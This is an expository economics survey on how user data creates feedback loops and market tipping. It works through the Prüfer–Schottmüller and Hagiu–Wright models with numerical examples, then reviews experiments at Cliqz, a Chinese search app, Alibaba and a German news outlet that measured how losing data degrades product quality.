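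Research is the exception. In another version of the model, each period's improvement adds to the quality a firm already has, and firms with better forecasts make larger improvements. A company with a data lead then improves faster every period, so its products pull further ahead, and it would keep its past improvements even if it lost all its data. This resembles the case without a quality ceiling, where Prüfer and Schottmüller found that markets tip. The result depends on whether data on what customers do can lead to new technology, as opposed to better use of existing technology. Farboodi and Veldkamp leave that open and recommend that statisticians measure data used for research separately.

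### Efficient, unless firms use data to take customers

The model's steady state is efficient, meaning that a planner who cared only about consumers would choose the same amounts of capital and traded data. This is because a firm that makes one more good receives the full value of the resulting data, either through its own later products or by selling it. The planner, too, can get data only by making goods. The steady state is therefore efficient even though data has increasing returns early on and many firms can use it at once.

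The result changes if data helps a firm win customers from its rivals without improving anyone's product. In that version, a firm's quality depends partly on how accurate it is compared with other firms. In the extreme case, each firm's gain is another's loss, so average quality stays the same however much data firms have. Each firm is too small to notice the harm it does, so together they produce too much and collect too much data.

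Asriyan and Kohlhas find a different source of conflict in their model of American firms. Better information makes firms more productive, but it also helps them charge each customer closer to the most they would pay, so a firm's gain from information differs from society's. The firms in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model have no market power, so that model's efficiency result can't show whether a dominant firm's data harms consumers.

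### What data adds to GDP

GDP counts the money customers pay but misses the data they provide in exchange for goods and services. To estimate how much it misses, Farboodi and Veldkamp treat the economy as one typical firm. They measure its stock of knowledge by comparing public companies' sales forecasts with their actual sales. The average squared error fell from about 9% to 4% between 2003 and 2013, so precision roughly doubled.

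They then choose the remaining parameters so that the model matches the path of real GDP, an official estimate that firms invested $72 billion in their own data in 2003, and survey evidence on how much firms cut investment when uncertainty rises. To value one year's data, they calculate how much less the typical firm would be worth if it had received no data that year.

They conclude that GDP should have been 3–6% higher each year from 2003 to 2018. They also estimate how GDP would have differed with no data or unlimited data:

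| | 2003 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| With no data | 12% lower | 22% lower |
| With infinite data | almost 30% higher | 12% higher |

By these figures, firms had achieved a little under a third of the possible gain from data by 2003 and almost two thirds by 2018. Data had become more important to the economy, but the benefit still available from more of it had more than halved. According to the model, firms that were ahead in 2018 therefore had less to gain from extra data than firms in 2003 did.

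The size of the estimate depends heavily on how quickly data ages. In 2003, a year's data was worth about ten times as much over its whole life as in a single period. If data lost three quarters of its usefulness every year, most of that extra value would disappear.

Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp estimate a much lower figure, about 1.5% of GDP, which stayed stable for most of two decades. They find that the median firm's own data cuts the variance of its forecast by 71% but raises its gross profit by only about 1.4%. Their 1.5% counts the data twice, once as an investment by firms and once as goods that customers received without paying money for them.

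Fernald rejects the second count. When a pharmacy offers loyalty-card customers two bottles of shampoo for the price of one, it pays for their data with a discount, and GDP already records the purchase as two bottles at half price. He thinks the first count is also too high, because it compares companies' forecasts with predictions based only on the previous year's revenue. When firms issued their 2008 forecasts early that year, anyone could see from the news that a recession was coming, so part of what looks like private data was public knowledge. He estimates the missing investment at about 0.5% of GDP.

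In *Discussion of The Missing Value of Data*, Papanikolaou (2026) questions whether forecast errors measure how much data a firm has. Good managers may forecast well and earn higher profits for other reasons, and some managers overreact or underreact to news however much data they have. When Bhutani and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in management, the estimated link between accuracy and profit fell by about half. This comparison doesn't account for changes in management, such as a new chief executive who could improve both forecasts and profits.

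All of these estimates rely on how well a company predicts its own sales, which is a narrow use of data. Fernald gives the example of Google, whose data is valuable mainly for reasons other than forecasting its revenue. The GDP figures therefore can't show how much a search engine or an AI assistant improves when more people use it.

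## Models of rival firms that learn from their customers

Firms in Farboodi and Veldkamp's models do not respond to one another, but in two other models, a pair of rivals do. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the firms compete by improving quality, and almost any early lead ends in monopoly. In Hagiu and Wright's, they compete on price, and a newcomer with a better product can often displace a leader that has more data.

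### A race to improve

In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, every consumer uses one of two products in each period and pays nothing for it. A firm's revenue equals its share of users, as it might if advertisers paid instead. If Δ is firm 1's quality minus firm 2's, firm 1's share is (1 + Δ)/2. With a quality lead of 0.2, firm 1 gets 60% of users, and with a lead of 1 it gets all of them.

The firms take turns to invest. A firm that raises its quality by x pays

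cost = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

Here D is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard the product is to improve, and α measures how much a lack of user data adds to the cost. Data from earlier periods has no value in this model, but quality lasts, so a firm keeps the improvements it once made cheaply.

To see how the race develops, take α = 0.4 and γ = 1, which Prüfer and Schottmüller use in a simulation, and suppose that each firm cares only about the current period. An extra unit of quality raises a firm's share by half, so the firm invests until the next unit would cost one half. A firm with 90% of users then improves its product by 0.46, and a firm with 10% improves it by 0.14. If the two start with equal quality, the equations give this path:

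| Period | Firm investing | Gain in quality | Firm 1's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 1 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 2 | Firm 2 | 0.24 | 53% |
| 5 | Firm 1 | 0.33 | 74% |
| 6 | Firm 2 | 0.20 | 64% |
| 9 | Firm 1 | 0.39 | 92% |
| 10 | Firm 2 | 0.13 | 85% |
| 11 | Firm 1 | 0.29 | 100% |
| 12 | Firm 2 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 13 | Firm 1 | 0.10 | 100% |

The pattern of periods 12 and 13 then repeats forever. Firm 1 wins only because it invested first. Firm 2 improves its product every time it can, but it has fewer users to learn from, so its improvements are smaller and it falls further behind in each round.

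Only one starting position keeps either firm from taking the whole market. If firm 2 begins with a lead of about 0.136, or 57% of users, its head start cancels firm 1's advantage from moving first, and the firms take turns leading by that amount. From any other position, the distance from this balance grows by 20% a period (a factor of 1 + α/2γ) until one firm has the whole market. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove a similar result for firms that plan ahead. In their model, the range of starting gaps from which both firms keep some users throughout shrinks exponentially towards zero as the game gets longer.

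Prüfer and Schottmüller are less certain about firms that start nearly level and care a great deal about the future. In a game with no end, such firms could settle into other patterns of behaviour. For this case they rely on numerical simulations, which also show tipping.

### After the market tips

By the end of the table, each firm improves its product by 0.10 a turn, a third of firm 1's improvement at the start. Firm 2 wins back 5% of users whenever it invests, and firm 1 recovers them a period later.

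Firm 1 can do better by building a slightly larger lead. Once the gap passes 1.01, a comeback costs firm 2 more than firm 2 would earn in that period. If firm 1 considers only the current period, it has no reason to build this lead, because it already has every user. The weight it gives the future is the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's simulation with δ at 0.25, firm 1 drives firm 2 out, and then both stop investing for good. The monopolist still collects data, but uses it only to deter rivals, since it could cheaply beat any that returned.

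Prüfer and Schottmüller regard this loss of innovation as the main harm from tipping. Innovation stops completely in their model because they assume that a monopolist gains nothing from better quality. In practice, a search company with every user might still improve its results so that people search more often.

The halt also disappears if quality decays, for instance because tastes change, since the leader must then keep investing a little. Decay works against tipping because the better product has more quality to lose, much as a firm with more data loses more of it in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model. If a product keeps a fraction μ of its quality each period, the proof of tipping requires μ(μ + α/2γ) to exceed 1. With the numbers above, this condition holds if a product keeps at least about 90.5% of its quality each period.

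A newcomer has a harder task than firm 2 did because it starts with no users. With the same numbers, building a product of quality 1 from nothing costs it 0.9, almost as much as the entire market earns in a period. The incumbent then gets the next chance to invest. Unless the newcomer can improve its product more cheaply than the incumbent, it must win more than half of all users at once (57% in the example), or it will lose them all. Some newcomers with better technology will therefore stay out. An incumbent might buy such a firm and combine the firm's technology with its own data, but it would then have no rival to push it to improve.

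### From one market to the next

The same mechanism can help a firm enter markets that have not relied on data. In such a market, an established firm's cost of improvement does not fall as it gains users, as was true of publishers of paper maps. A data-driven entrant may begin with a worse product, but its cost of improvement falls with every user it wins. Prüfer and Schottmüller show that if the entrant gains on the established firm in the first round of competition, the market eventually tips to the entrant. The established firm's best defence is to make its product so good beforehand, without relying on data, that entry would be too expensive.

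Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected if user data from one lowers the cost of improving products in the other. Google learned from its many search queries about places what people wanted to find on a map, and Google Maps could use that information from the start. A firm that dominates one market can enter a connected one, dominate it too, and move on to a third. Data from the new market may also strengthen the firm in its original one. They therefore predict that a market will tip sooner if its leader has found a second use for the data.

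The strength of this domino effect depends on how useful data from one market is in another, which the model takes as given. x.ai's founder said that Google's email and calendar records contained nothing useful for training a scheduling assistant, so data from one product may not help improve even a closely related one.

### Competing on price

Hagiu and Wright consider an incumbent and an entrant that set prices in every period. Customers all value the products in the same way and choose the better deal, so one firm sells to everyone. Each product has a basic value, s, plus an improvement, f(n), that the firm has learned from n periods of past sales, up to a ceiling. Firms learn automatically from sales, so they choose only their prices.

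One firm takes the whole market here too, so the models differ over which firm wins. According to Hagiu and Wright's June 2020 draft, the entrant wins if its basic value exceeds the incumbent's by at least a cutoff. With the terms rearranged, this is

cutoff = (1 − δ) × Σ δᵗ [ f_I(N_I + t) − f_E(N_E + t) ]

The sum covers the current period (t = 0) and all future ones. N_I and N_E are the numbers of periods in which the incumbent and the entrant have already sold, and each learning function f stays flat once it reaches its ceiling. The term in square brackets is the incumbent's lead in learning after t more periods, with each firm's learning calculated as if it had made every sale in those periods. The cutoff is therefore a weighted average of the incumbent's present and future leads, with more weight on nearer periods. In their published 2023 article, Hagiu and Wright identify the same influences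 on a firm's advantage, namely the shape of the learning functions, the differences between them and the amount of data each firm has.

Suppose both firms gain one unit of value from each period of sales, up to three. The incumbent has all three and the entrant has none. If the entrant won every period, it would trail by 3, then 2, then 1, then 0. With δ at 0.9, the cutoff is 0.1 × (3 + 1.8 + 0.81), or 0.56. With δ at 0.5, it is 0.5 × (3 + 1 + 0.25), or 2.13.

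An entrant whose basic product is better by 1 can therefore win when δ is 0.9, even though its product is worse overall for two periods. It attracts customers by selling below cost:

| Period | What the entrant has learned | Its price compared with cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 below |
| 2 | 1 | 1 below |
| 3 | 2 | equal |
| 4 onwards | 3 | 1 above |

The incumbent sells at cost throughout and still loses to the entrant. It has nothing more to learn, so selling at a loss would give it no future advantage. If δ is 0.9, the entrant's stream of profits and losses has a present value of 4.39, so the early losses are worth bearing. If δ is 0.5, the present value is −2.25 and the entrant does not try.

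δ depends partly on how long it takes to learn. At an interest rate of 5% a year, δ is about 0.95 if a period lasts a year, and falls to 0.5 only if a period lasts about fourteen years. The cutoff falls towards zero as learning gets faster, so a head start in data gives little advantage if a newcomer could collect the same data in a few weeks.

If both products must be free, however, the entrant cannot compete by cutting its price. Customers compare the products as they are today, so the entrant must be better by the full 3. Hagiu and Wright assume that production costs are high enough for a firm to sell below cost without ever paying people to use its product. Many online services cost little to provide and are already free, so the cutoff of 3 fits them better than 0.56.

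### Where the models disagree

Prüfer and Schottmüller put no ceiling on quality, so a leader can keep improving for as long as it has a reason to. Raising the ceiling in Hagiu and Wright's model shows how much this matters. The incumbent again starts with 3 units and the entrant with none, and both gain one unit per period of sales:

| Ceiling on learning | Cutoff if δ = 0.9 | Cutoff if δ = 0.5 |
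|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 2.13 |
| 6 | 1.22 | 2.89 |
| None | 3 | 3 |

Without a ceiling, the gap of 3 never closes, however patient the entrant's investors are. The laggard in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model is even worse off, because it improves more slowly than the leader.

They acknowledge that with a ceiling the laggard would catch up, but only if some customers always prefer its product, because a firm without sales learns nothing. In Hagiu and Wright's model, no customers have such a preference, so the entrant has to charge low prices to win its first sales. A ceiling therefore helps a newcomer only if the newcomer can attract customers while its product is worse. Smart thermostats probably meet both conditions, but a free search engine may meet neither.

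A lead in data matters less if the entrant learns faster. If the entrant gained two units a period, to a maximum of six, then with δ at 0.9 it would win even if its basic product were worse by up to 1.88. Such an entrant resembles the newcomers with higher data-savviness in the 2019 model.

Algorithms that let both firms learn from less data can help either the leader or the entrant, depending on how much data the firms already have. Hagiu and Wright study learning curves that stay flat until a firm has some minimum amount of data, then rise, then level off. If neither firm has reached the minimum, lowering it helps the leader, which passes it sooner and so gains its advantage earlier. If both are on the rising part, reducing the data needed to reach the top helps the entrant, because the leader has less time to profit from being ahead.

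### Who gets the benefit

In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, the firm that creates more total value, including value from what it will learn later, wins. An entrant that would eventually be better can cover its early losses with later profits. This result depends on firms looking ahead without limit. If the game lasts a fixed number of periods and both firms have the same learning curve with diminishing returns, an incumbent that is ahead wins more often than is efficient.

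Even when customers choose the right firm, they may not share the gains, because competition gives them only as much as the losing firm is willing to offer. If the basic products in the example are equally good, the incumbent charges 3 above cost in every period and keeps all the value its data adds. An entrant that falls just short of the cutoff still prices below cost to try to win, which holds the incumbent's price down. But according to Hagiu's summary of the published paper, the entrant stops doing this as the incumbent improves, so customers end up worse off.

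### Learning about one customer

The cutoff formula stays the same when a firm learns about each customer separately. In this case, N_I and N_E count how often that customer has used each product, and both firms can offer the customer a personal price.

The incumbent can extract less from each customer under within-user learning than under across-user learning. Suppose again that the basic products are equal, that δ is 0.9 and that the customer has already taught the incumbent all it can learn. If they moved to the entrant, they would lose 3 units of value in the first period, 2 in the next and 1 in the one after, because they would have to teach the new product from scratch. The present value of this loss is 5.61, which is the most the incumbent can extract over the whole relationship. Under across-user learning, the incumbent can charge 3 above cost for ever, because no customer can improve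 the entrant's product by moving alone. That profit has a present value of 30 per customer.

Hagiu and Wright prove that the winner earns less from within-user learning than from across-user learning as long as at least one firm still has something to learn. This is because customers who know that a product will be hard to leave demand a lower price before choosing it. If customers don't look ahead, they don't demand a lower price, and the incumbent earns as much as it would under across-user learning.

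Within-user learning also makes free products easier to challenge. Customers who plan ahead will accept a worse free product for a while if it will suit them better later, so the cutoff in the example stays at 0.56.

A right for customers to take their history to a new firm would remove this switching cost if the new firm could use the history as well as the old one did. European law has given people a right to move their personal data since 2018. For customised language models, Hagiu asks whether the log that users take with them should include the provider's data as well as their own.

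### When customers care what others choose

Prüfer and Schottmüller call their mechanism an indirect network effect, but customers in their model use whichever product is better today, so they never need to guess what others will do. The same is true in Hagiu and Wright's basic model, where customers can switch freely next period.

Customers' expectations begin to matter in three situations that Hagiu and Wright examine. In one, the product improves while people are using it, so its value this month depends on how many others use it this month. With δ at 0.9 in the running example, an entrant needs an advantage of 0.29 if customers manage to choose the product that is best for them as a group, and 0.56 if they all expect the incumbent to win.

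People buy some products, such as operating systems and connected devices, once and use them for years. Buyers of these products want the one that later buyers will also choose, since it will learn the most.

The remaining case combines across-user and within-user learning, and it arises even if both products are free and neither firm has any data yet. Suppose that learning from everyone adds 1 to a product's value, and that a customer's own history adds another 1 after a single period of use. If customers expect everybody to choose the incumbent, the entrant's basic product must be better by 0.9 (with δ = 0.9) to be sure of winning. If they expect everybody to choose the better product, any advantage is enough. If either kind of learning is missing, expectations don't matter and any advantage is enough.

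Hagiu and Wright conclude that regulators should worry less about firms learning from customer data than about ordinary network effects, because many customers judge a product only by what it offers now. This is somewhat reassuring where firms can compete on price. But in their model, when both products are free and what a firm learns from one customer improves its product for others, these are the customers who keep an entrant out.

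### Making the leader share

Forced data sharing removes the cause of tipping in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model. Both firms then pay γx²/2 for an improvement, however many users they have, so the rival keeps competing and the leader keeps innovating in response. With the numbers used earlier, each firm improves its product by 0.5 on its turn, compared with 0.10 after the market tips, and firm 1's share alternates between 75% and 50%.

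Total welfare could still fall, because two firms now pay for improvements where one or neither did before. Prüfer and Schottmüller's simulations suggest that sharing data does more good than harm if user data strongly affects the cost of improvement.

A drawback of data sharing in Hagiu and Wright's model is that it can give an entrant less reason to offer low prices. The entrant sells below cost to obtain data, so it has less reason to do this if a regulator is about to hand it the incumbent's data. An example is a rule that makes the incumbent share everything at the end of the first period, with δ at 0.9 and a ceiling of 3.

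If the basic products are equally good, each customer gains 27 in present value. The entrant would not have challenged the incumbent anyway, and after sharing it offers 3 more units of value, which forces the incumbent to cut its price by 3 in every later period.

If the entrant's basic product is better by 1, data sharing makes customers worse off. Without sharing, the entrant would win immediately by selling at 2 below cost. With sharing, it waits a period for the free data, the incumbent charges more in the meantime, and each customer loses 2. From the second period on, customers are equally well off in both cases.

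Customers lose from sharing over a wide range of entrant advantages, from about 0.54 to 3, but they never lose more than about 2.4 and can gain as much as 27. Sharing also never reduces total welfare in this model. The case against it is therefore weaker in this example than Hagiu and Wright's description of its effect on consumers as "ambiguous" might suggest. Under within-user learning, customers begin to lose at an advantage of 0.29 instead of 0.54, because firms already compete harder for each customer without a sharing rule.

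The models reach different conclusions about data sharing because customers benefit in different ways. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, customers benefit when firms spend on quality, and sharing makes quality cheaper to improve. Customers in Hagiu and Wright's model benefit when firms cut prices to win their data, which sharing can make unnecessary. This drawback should largely disappear for free products.

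Firms might also agree to share data without a legal order. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) models rivals that can share training data before they compete, with each firm's profit depending on the precision of every firm's model. Sharing seems unattractive in such a market because a better-informed rival immediately takes customers away.

Privacy rules can have the opposite effect from data sharing. Hagiu and Wright point out that a limit on what all firms collect does not harm an incumbent that has finished learning, but it slows down an entrant. If such a limit halved the entrant's speed of learning in the example, the cutoff would rise from 0.56 to 0.89.

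### Data and markups

Economists often judge market power by markups, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. This can be misleading. The entrant in the price example follows a single plan throughout, but its markup is negative while it competes for the market and positive once it has won.

Eeckhout and Veldkamp (2024), in *Data and Markups*, describe several ways data changes markups even when a firm's power over prices stays the same. Better forecasts make production less risky, so firms produce more and prices fall. Better forecasts also make it worthwhile to invest in cutting production costs, which raises markups. If a firm values the data that comes with each sale, it lowers its price to sell more, as in the barter that Farboodi and Veldkamp describe.

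Data also changes which goods a firm makes. Suppose two firms make the same two goods, which each cost $10 to make and sell for $11 and $15. A firm that makes equal numbers of each has an average markup of 30%. A firm that can tell from its data which good will be more profitable might make three of the $15 good for every one of the other, and its average markup would be 40% even though it charges the same prices. Firms with more data may therefore appear to have more market power than they do.

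In the latest revision of the paper, Eeckhout and Veldkamp use this effect to explain why markups weighted by firms' sales have risen faster than those weighted by costs. Their model can account for 82% of the growth in that gap between 2010 and 2020, but it treats all data alike and doesn't include a loop in which customers' data locks out a rival.

Economists also disagree about how much markups have risen. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated in 2020 that the average American markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications: Comment* (Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu, 2026) found that this estimate left out 27% of the available observations. With those included, markups rose much less until late in the period, and almost all of the increase came from finance and insurance firms.

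## Experiments that change how much user data a product has

Models of data feedback loops assume that more user data makes a better product, which is hard to test by observing companies. Google's results may be better because it has more search data, or because it has more engineers, more computers and a larger index of the web. Comparing queries within one search engine has a similar problem, because popular queries have more data but may also be easier to answer.

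An experiment avoids this by keeping the product the same and changing only the data it works with. Researchers have run such experiments, or something close to them, in web search, online shopping and news. Losing data made the product worse in each case, but by very different amounts.

### Taking data away from Cliqz

In April 2020, Cliqz, a small privacy-focused search engine in Munich, agreed to produce search results without parts of its data so that four economists could measure how much worse the results became. One of the economists was Jens Prüfer, a co-author of the two-firm tipping model.

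Cliqz's user data were counts of how often people clicked on each web page after typing a given query. Cliqz also pooled counts from similar queries, so a search for "Lady Gaga best hits" could draw on clicks from "Lady Gaga hits". To simulate having half the data, Cliqz halved every count and rounded down, keeping its algorithm and web index unchanged.

For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025), Cliqz took a week of queries from people who used its software and sorted the distinct queries into five groups by popularity. The top group held the most popular 0.2% of queries and the bottom group the least popular 75%. The researchers drew 1,000 queries from each group, and Cliqz produced results for all 5,000 at twelve levels of data, from 100% down to 0.1%.

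People then judged the first five results for 493 of these queries, at five of the twelve levels. Two research assistants and 563 people hired online scored each list from 1 (completely dissatisfied) to 7 (completely satisfied), without knowing which search engine had produced it. When Cliqz returned no results, the researchers entered a score of 1.

The study's supplement, *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, contains estimates that compare the same queries at different levels of data and adjust for how generous each assessor was. From these, the table shows how many points the average score fell when Cliqz had only part of its data:

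| Query group | Searches per query that week | Share of all searches | With 50% of data | With 20% | With 10% | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 72.1 | 11% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 higher | 0.61 |
| Popular | 9.8 | 6% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Less popular | 3.2 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 3.14 |
| Rare | 1.2 | 18% | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 2.78 |
| Rarest | 1.0 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 2.79 |

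On the most popular queries, Cliqz did as well with a tenth of its data as with all of it, but on the rarest, losing just half the data lowered its score by about a third of a point. Returns to data diminished for every group of queries, though results for rare queries were still improving as the last of the data was added.

Klein and colleagues say that more data stops helping the three more popular groups of queries at about 20% of what Cliqz had. That seems a little early for the third group, which gains 0.33 points between 20% and 100%, nearly as much as the rare queries do, but it gains almost nothing beyond 50%.

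The rare queries matter because the two rarest groups together make up 95% of distinct queries and 74% of all searches.

### Cliqz against Google and Bing

The same people also scored results from Google and Bing for the same queries:

| Query group | Cliqz (all its data) | Bing | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 |
| Popular | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Less popular | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 |
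| Rare | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 |
| Rarest | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 |

Cliqz, a small search company, trailed Google by about 0.2 points on popular queries and by a full point on the rarest. When query groups are weighted by their share of searches, the two rarest groups account for more than 90% of the overall gap.

Part of the gap arose because Cliqz sometimes found no results, while Google and Bing always found some. Even with all its data, Cliqz returned an empty page for 16 of the 493 queries, 15 of them in the two rarest groups. With 1% of its data, it did so for 250. Among the 243 queries for which Cliqz found results at every level of data, its gap with Google on the rarest queries was about half as large as in the full set, but these were probably easier queries.

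Within the same product, the results for popular queries support Hagiu and Wright's argument that the gains from data often run out quickly. The results for rare queries are closer to Prüfer and Schottmüller's assumption that quality has no ceiling, at least within the range that Cliqz could test.

### How far to trust the sizes

Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because a search engine that really had less data would also have trained its algorithm on less data and had noisier click counts.

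The rounding has the opposite effect. If only one person clicked on a page after typing a query, that click disappears as soon as Cliqz loses any data. In an example in the supplement, "halving" the data reduces 15 clicks to 4. So for rare queries, going from "half" the data to all of it may much more than double the data, and a true doubling would probably add less than 0.31 points.

Even at 0.31 points per doubling, Cliqz would have needed about nine times as much data to match Google on the rarest queries. Klein and colleagues don't claim that it could have caught up this way. Their experiment only removed data, so it can't show how Cliqz would have performed with more. Some of the gap may also come from Google's better algorithm or larger index.

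"Rare" also means rare among the people whose searches Cliqz recorded. A query that appeared once in Cliqz's records that week may have reached Google hundreds of times. This could explain why Google's score drops by only 0.6 points between the most popular queries and the rarest, while Cliqz's drops by 1.4. The 74% figure also depends on the size of the search engine. A larger one would receive many of the same queries often enough to learn from them, so the share of its searches where more data still helps a lot would be smaller.

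Cliqz's records also came from an unusual source, software in people's browsers that noted their searches on any search engine. Google handles around 90% of searches in Europe, so many of the clicks were probably on results that Google had ranked, and Cliqz was partly learning from Google. This weakens one of the researchers' checks, in which more data brought Cliqz's results closer to Google's. Records of clicks on Google's results would have that effect whether or not they made Cliqz better. Still, a small firm can gather search data this way without first persuading people to use its search engine.

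### Borrowing the leader's data through an interface

A newcomer can also pay the market leader to benefit from its data. A Chinese technology company did this when it added search suggestions to its mobile app. These are the phrases that appear under the search box as someone types. The company had too few good suggestions of its own, so it sent each query through an API to a leading Chinese search engine, which returned a list of suggestions for a fee per query. The company's own algorithm then ranked the suggestions from both sources and showed the best ones.

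The company received predictions that the leader had made from its own click records, so it benefited from the leader's data advantage without ever seeing the records.

Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, tested the effect of removing the leader's suggestions. From May to September 2021, about 1.2 million randomly chosen users saw suggestions from both the company and the leader, and another 1.2 million saw only the company's own. Over the 108 days, the click-through rate on suggestions (here, the share of lists in which someone clicked on one) was 4.6% lower without the leader's suggestions. In an earlier version of the study, *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms* (2023), they report a fall of 6.3% among heavy users and 3.5% among light ones.

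People who lost the leader's suggestions got around the worse ones by pressing the ordinary search button 5.7% more often. Lei and colleagues also estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85%. A 4.6% fall therefore implies a loss of less than 1% of top-result clicks on the results page, where a search company earns most of its money.

The damage also shrank with time, from 8–9% in the first three weeks to around 4% in the last few. Lei and colleagues checked whether people had got used to worse suggestions, but found the same pattern among first-time users of the search box. They think the company's own suggestions improved as it collected more clicks on them. Some of those clicks had gone to the leader's suggestions while the company relied on the leader.

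Detailed records for about 23,500 users support this explanation. The loss was about 85% smaller when the same person had typed the query before. Searches by other people also helped, but by the study's estimates it took about a hundred of them to cut the loss by roughly 40%. Learning from a user's own searches seems to have been much quicker than learning from other people's.

The company might have recovered faster if it had dropped the leader's suggestions for all users, because each version in the trial learned only from its own 1.2 million users, while about 100 million people a month used the company's search suggestions. A one-day trial would have made the leader's help look about twice as valuable as it was by the end of the longer trial. When Lei and colleagues ran a one-day trial in July 2021 with about 250,000 other users, removing the leader's suggestions cut click-through by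 6.4%. Ranking them lower instead cut it by 3.6%. Ranking them lower might be a sensible compromise for a newcomer, because it would keep some of the leader's help while the newcomer collected more clicks of its own.

The 2023 version of the Chinese study found losses on both mainstream and niche topics, but the published version attributes them to popular categories. A popular category such as health contains many unusual queries, so this does not contradict the Cliqz results, which suggest that borrowed data helps most with unusual searches.

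The trial isolates the effect of data less cleanly than the Cliqz experiment because the leader's suggestions combined its data with its algorithm, and nobody outside the leader could tell how much each contributed. Distillation, in which a firm trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, borrows a similar mixture, but this company showed the leader's predictions to users and did not train on them.

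### Shopping and news without personal data

The largest effect comes from an experiment on what a company knows about each customer. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which involved 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace. According to USC Marshall's account of the study (2023), half of the customers saw the usual home-page recommendations, based partly on their demographic details and their past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the other half, the algorithm could use only information about products and sellers.

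CKGSB (2024), the business school where Tianshu Sun teaches, reports that without personal data, customers clicked on recommendations 75.3% less often and the value of sales fell by 81.1%. Because the algorithm could not distinguish between customers, it showed nearly all of them the same bestsellers. It recommended about 280,000 different products instead of 4 million, and the top 1,000 products from leading brands filled 90% of the recommendation slots. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales value, compared with 79% for leading sellers.

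These effects are large, but they are of little help in judging whether a larger firm has better data than a smaller one. The experiment compares having a customer's whole history with having none of it. A small shop that a customer visits every week has that customer's history too. Alibaba's size may help by letting it compare that history with those of millions of other customers, but the experiment did not vary the number of other customers. The results are more relevant to how much a customer would lose by switching to another firm.

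The effect would probably have been smaller if Alibaba had had time to design a good home page that didn't need personal data. An experiment at a major German news outlet suggests that the effect of using personal data depends heavily on the alternative. The experiment, registered as *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), ran from December 2017 to April 2018. Some readers saw articles chosen by an algorithm that used their reading history, and others saw articles chosen by a human editor.

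In *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2021), the same researchers report that the algorithm raised clicks by only about 4%. It did worse than the editor for readers it had little data on, and the gains from more data on a reader shrank quickly. Data from other readers helped only if those readers had similar tastes. Because the researchers did not control how much each person had read before, some of these results may reflect differences between keen and occasional readers.

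Alibaba's algorithm had only bestsellers to fall back on, while the news outlet had a competent editor. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors* reports that Sen concluded from the news trial that data may give a publisher some advantage but probably not dominance. Editors also did consistently better on unexpected breaking news, for which the algorithm had little data.

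### Would users leave?

A worse product matters to the data feedback loop only if the firm loses customers because of it. Cliqz could have tested this by showing the weaker results to some of its users, but it didn't want to give them worse service. The scores come from people the researchers paid to look at the results, who had no reason to switch search engines. Two days after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

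Users of the Chinese app were free to leave, but over sixteen weeks both new and returning users searched no less often than before. Search suggestions are only a small part of the app, though, and its news, videos and books gave people other reasons to stay. Alibaba's customers did visit the site less, according to USC Marshall, but quality fell far more for them than it would at a rival with somewhat less data. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that sharing Google's data might have only a limited effect on Google's and Bing's market shares.

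The experiments also don't show whether a firm with less data could make up the difference in some other way. Klein and colleagues call data sharing a necessary condition for competition in search, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because they changed only Cliqz's data and didn't test what a better algorithm or more money would have achieved. Bing trailed Google by only 0.24 points on the rarest queries, despite having a small fraction of Google's users. The experiment also dates from 2020, and language models have since become much better at interpreting unusual queries, so a search engine may now need fewer clicks to answer them well.

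The experiments also could not show how a leader would respond to a rival that was catching up. The Chinese company's supplier, for example, could have raised its fee or withdrawn the suggestions, much as Google restricted access to its autocomplete service in 2015.

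## Usage logs and the shape of the learning curve

Few companies will make their product worse for an experiment, but every online company keeps records of how people use its product. Researchers can use these logs to compare queries that have a lot of data behind them with queries that have very little, across billions of searches instead of the 493 queries in the Cliqz test. Like the experiments, the logs help test whether more data improves the product. They also cover more of the learning curve, which relates the amount of user data a firm has to the quality of its product. The shape of that curve largely determines whether a leader's advantage lasts.

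### Curves that look alike today

Suppose one search engine has nine times as many clicks as its rival on some query, and both grow at the same rate, so the leader always has nine times as many. The rival now has 100 clicks and the leader has 900. Quality might rise with the number of clicks, x, in any of these ways:

- logarithm: 10 + 5 ln(x/100)
- ceiling: 20x/(x + 100)
- square root: √x

All three formulas give the rival a quality of 10 today, and in all three its next click adds 0.05. Someone who measured only that slope could not tell which curve the rival was on. But the leader's advantage develops very differently on each:

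| Rival's clicks | Leader's clicks | Quality gap: logarithm | Quality gap: ceiling | Quality gap: square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 11 | 8 | 20 |
| 400 | 3,600 | 11 | 3.5 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 14,400 | 11 | 1.0 | 80 |
| 6,400 | 57,600 | 11 | 0.3 | 160 |

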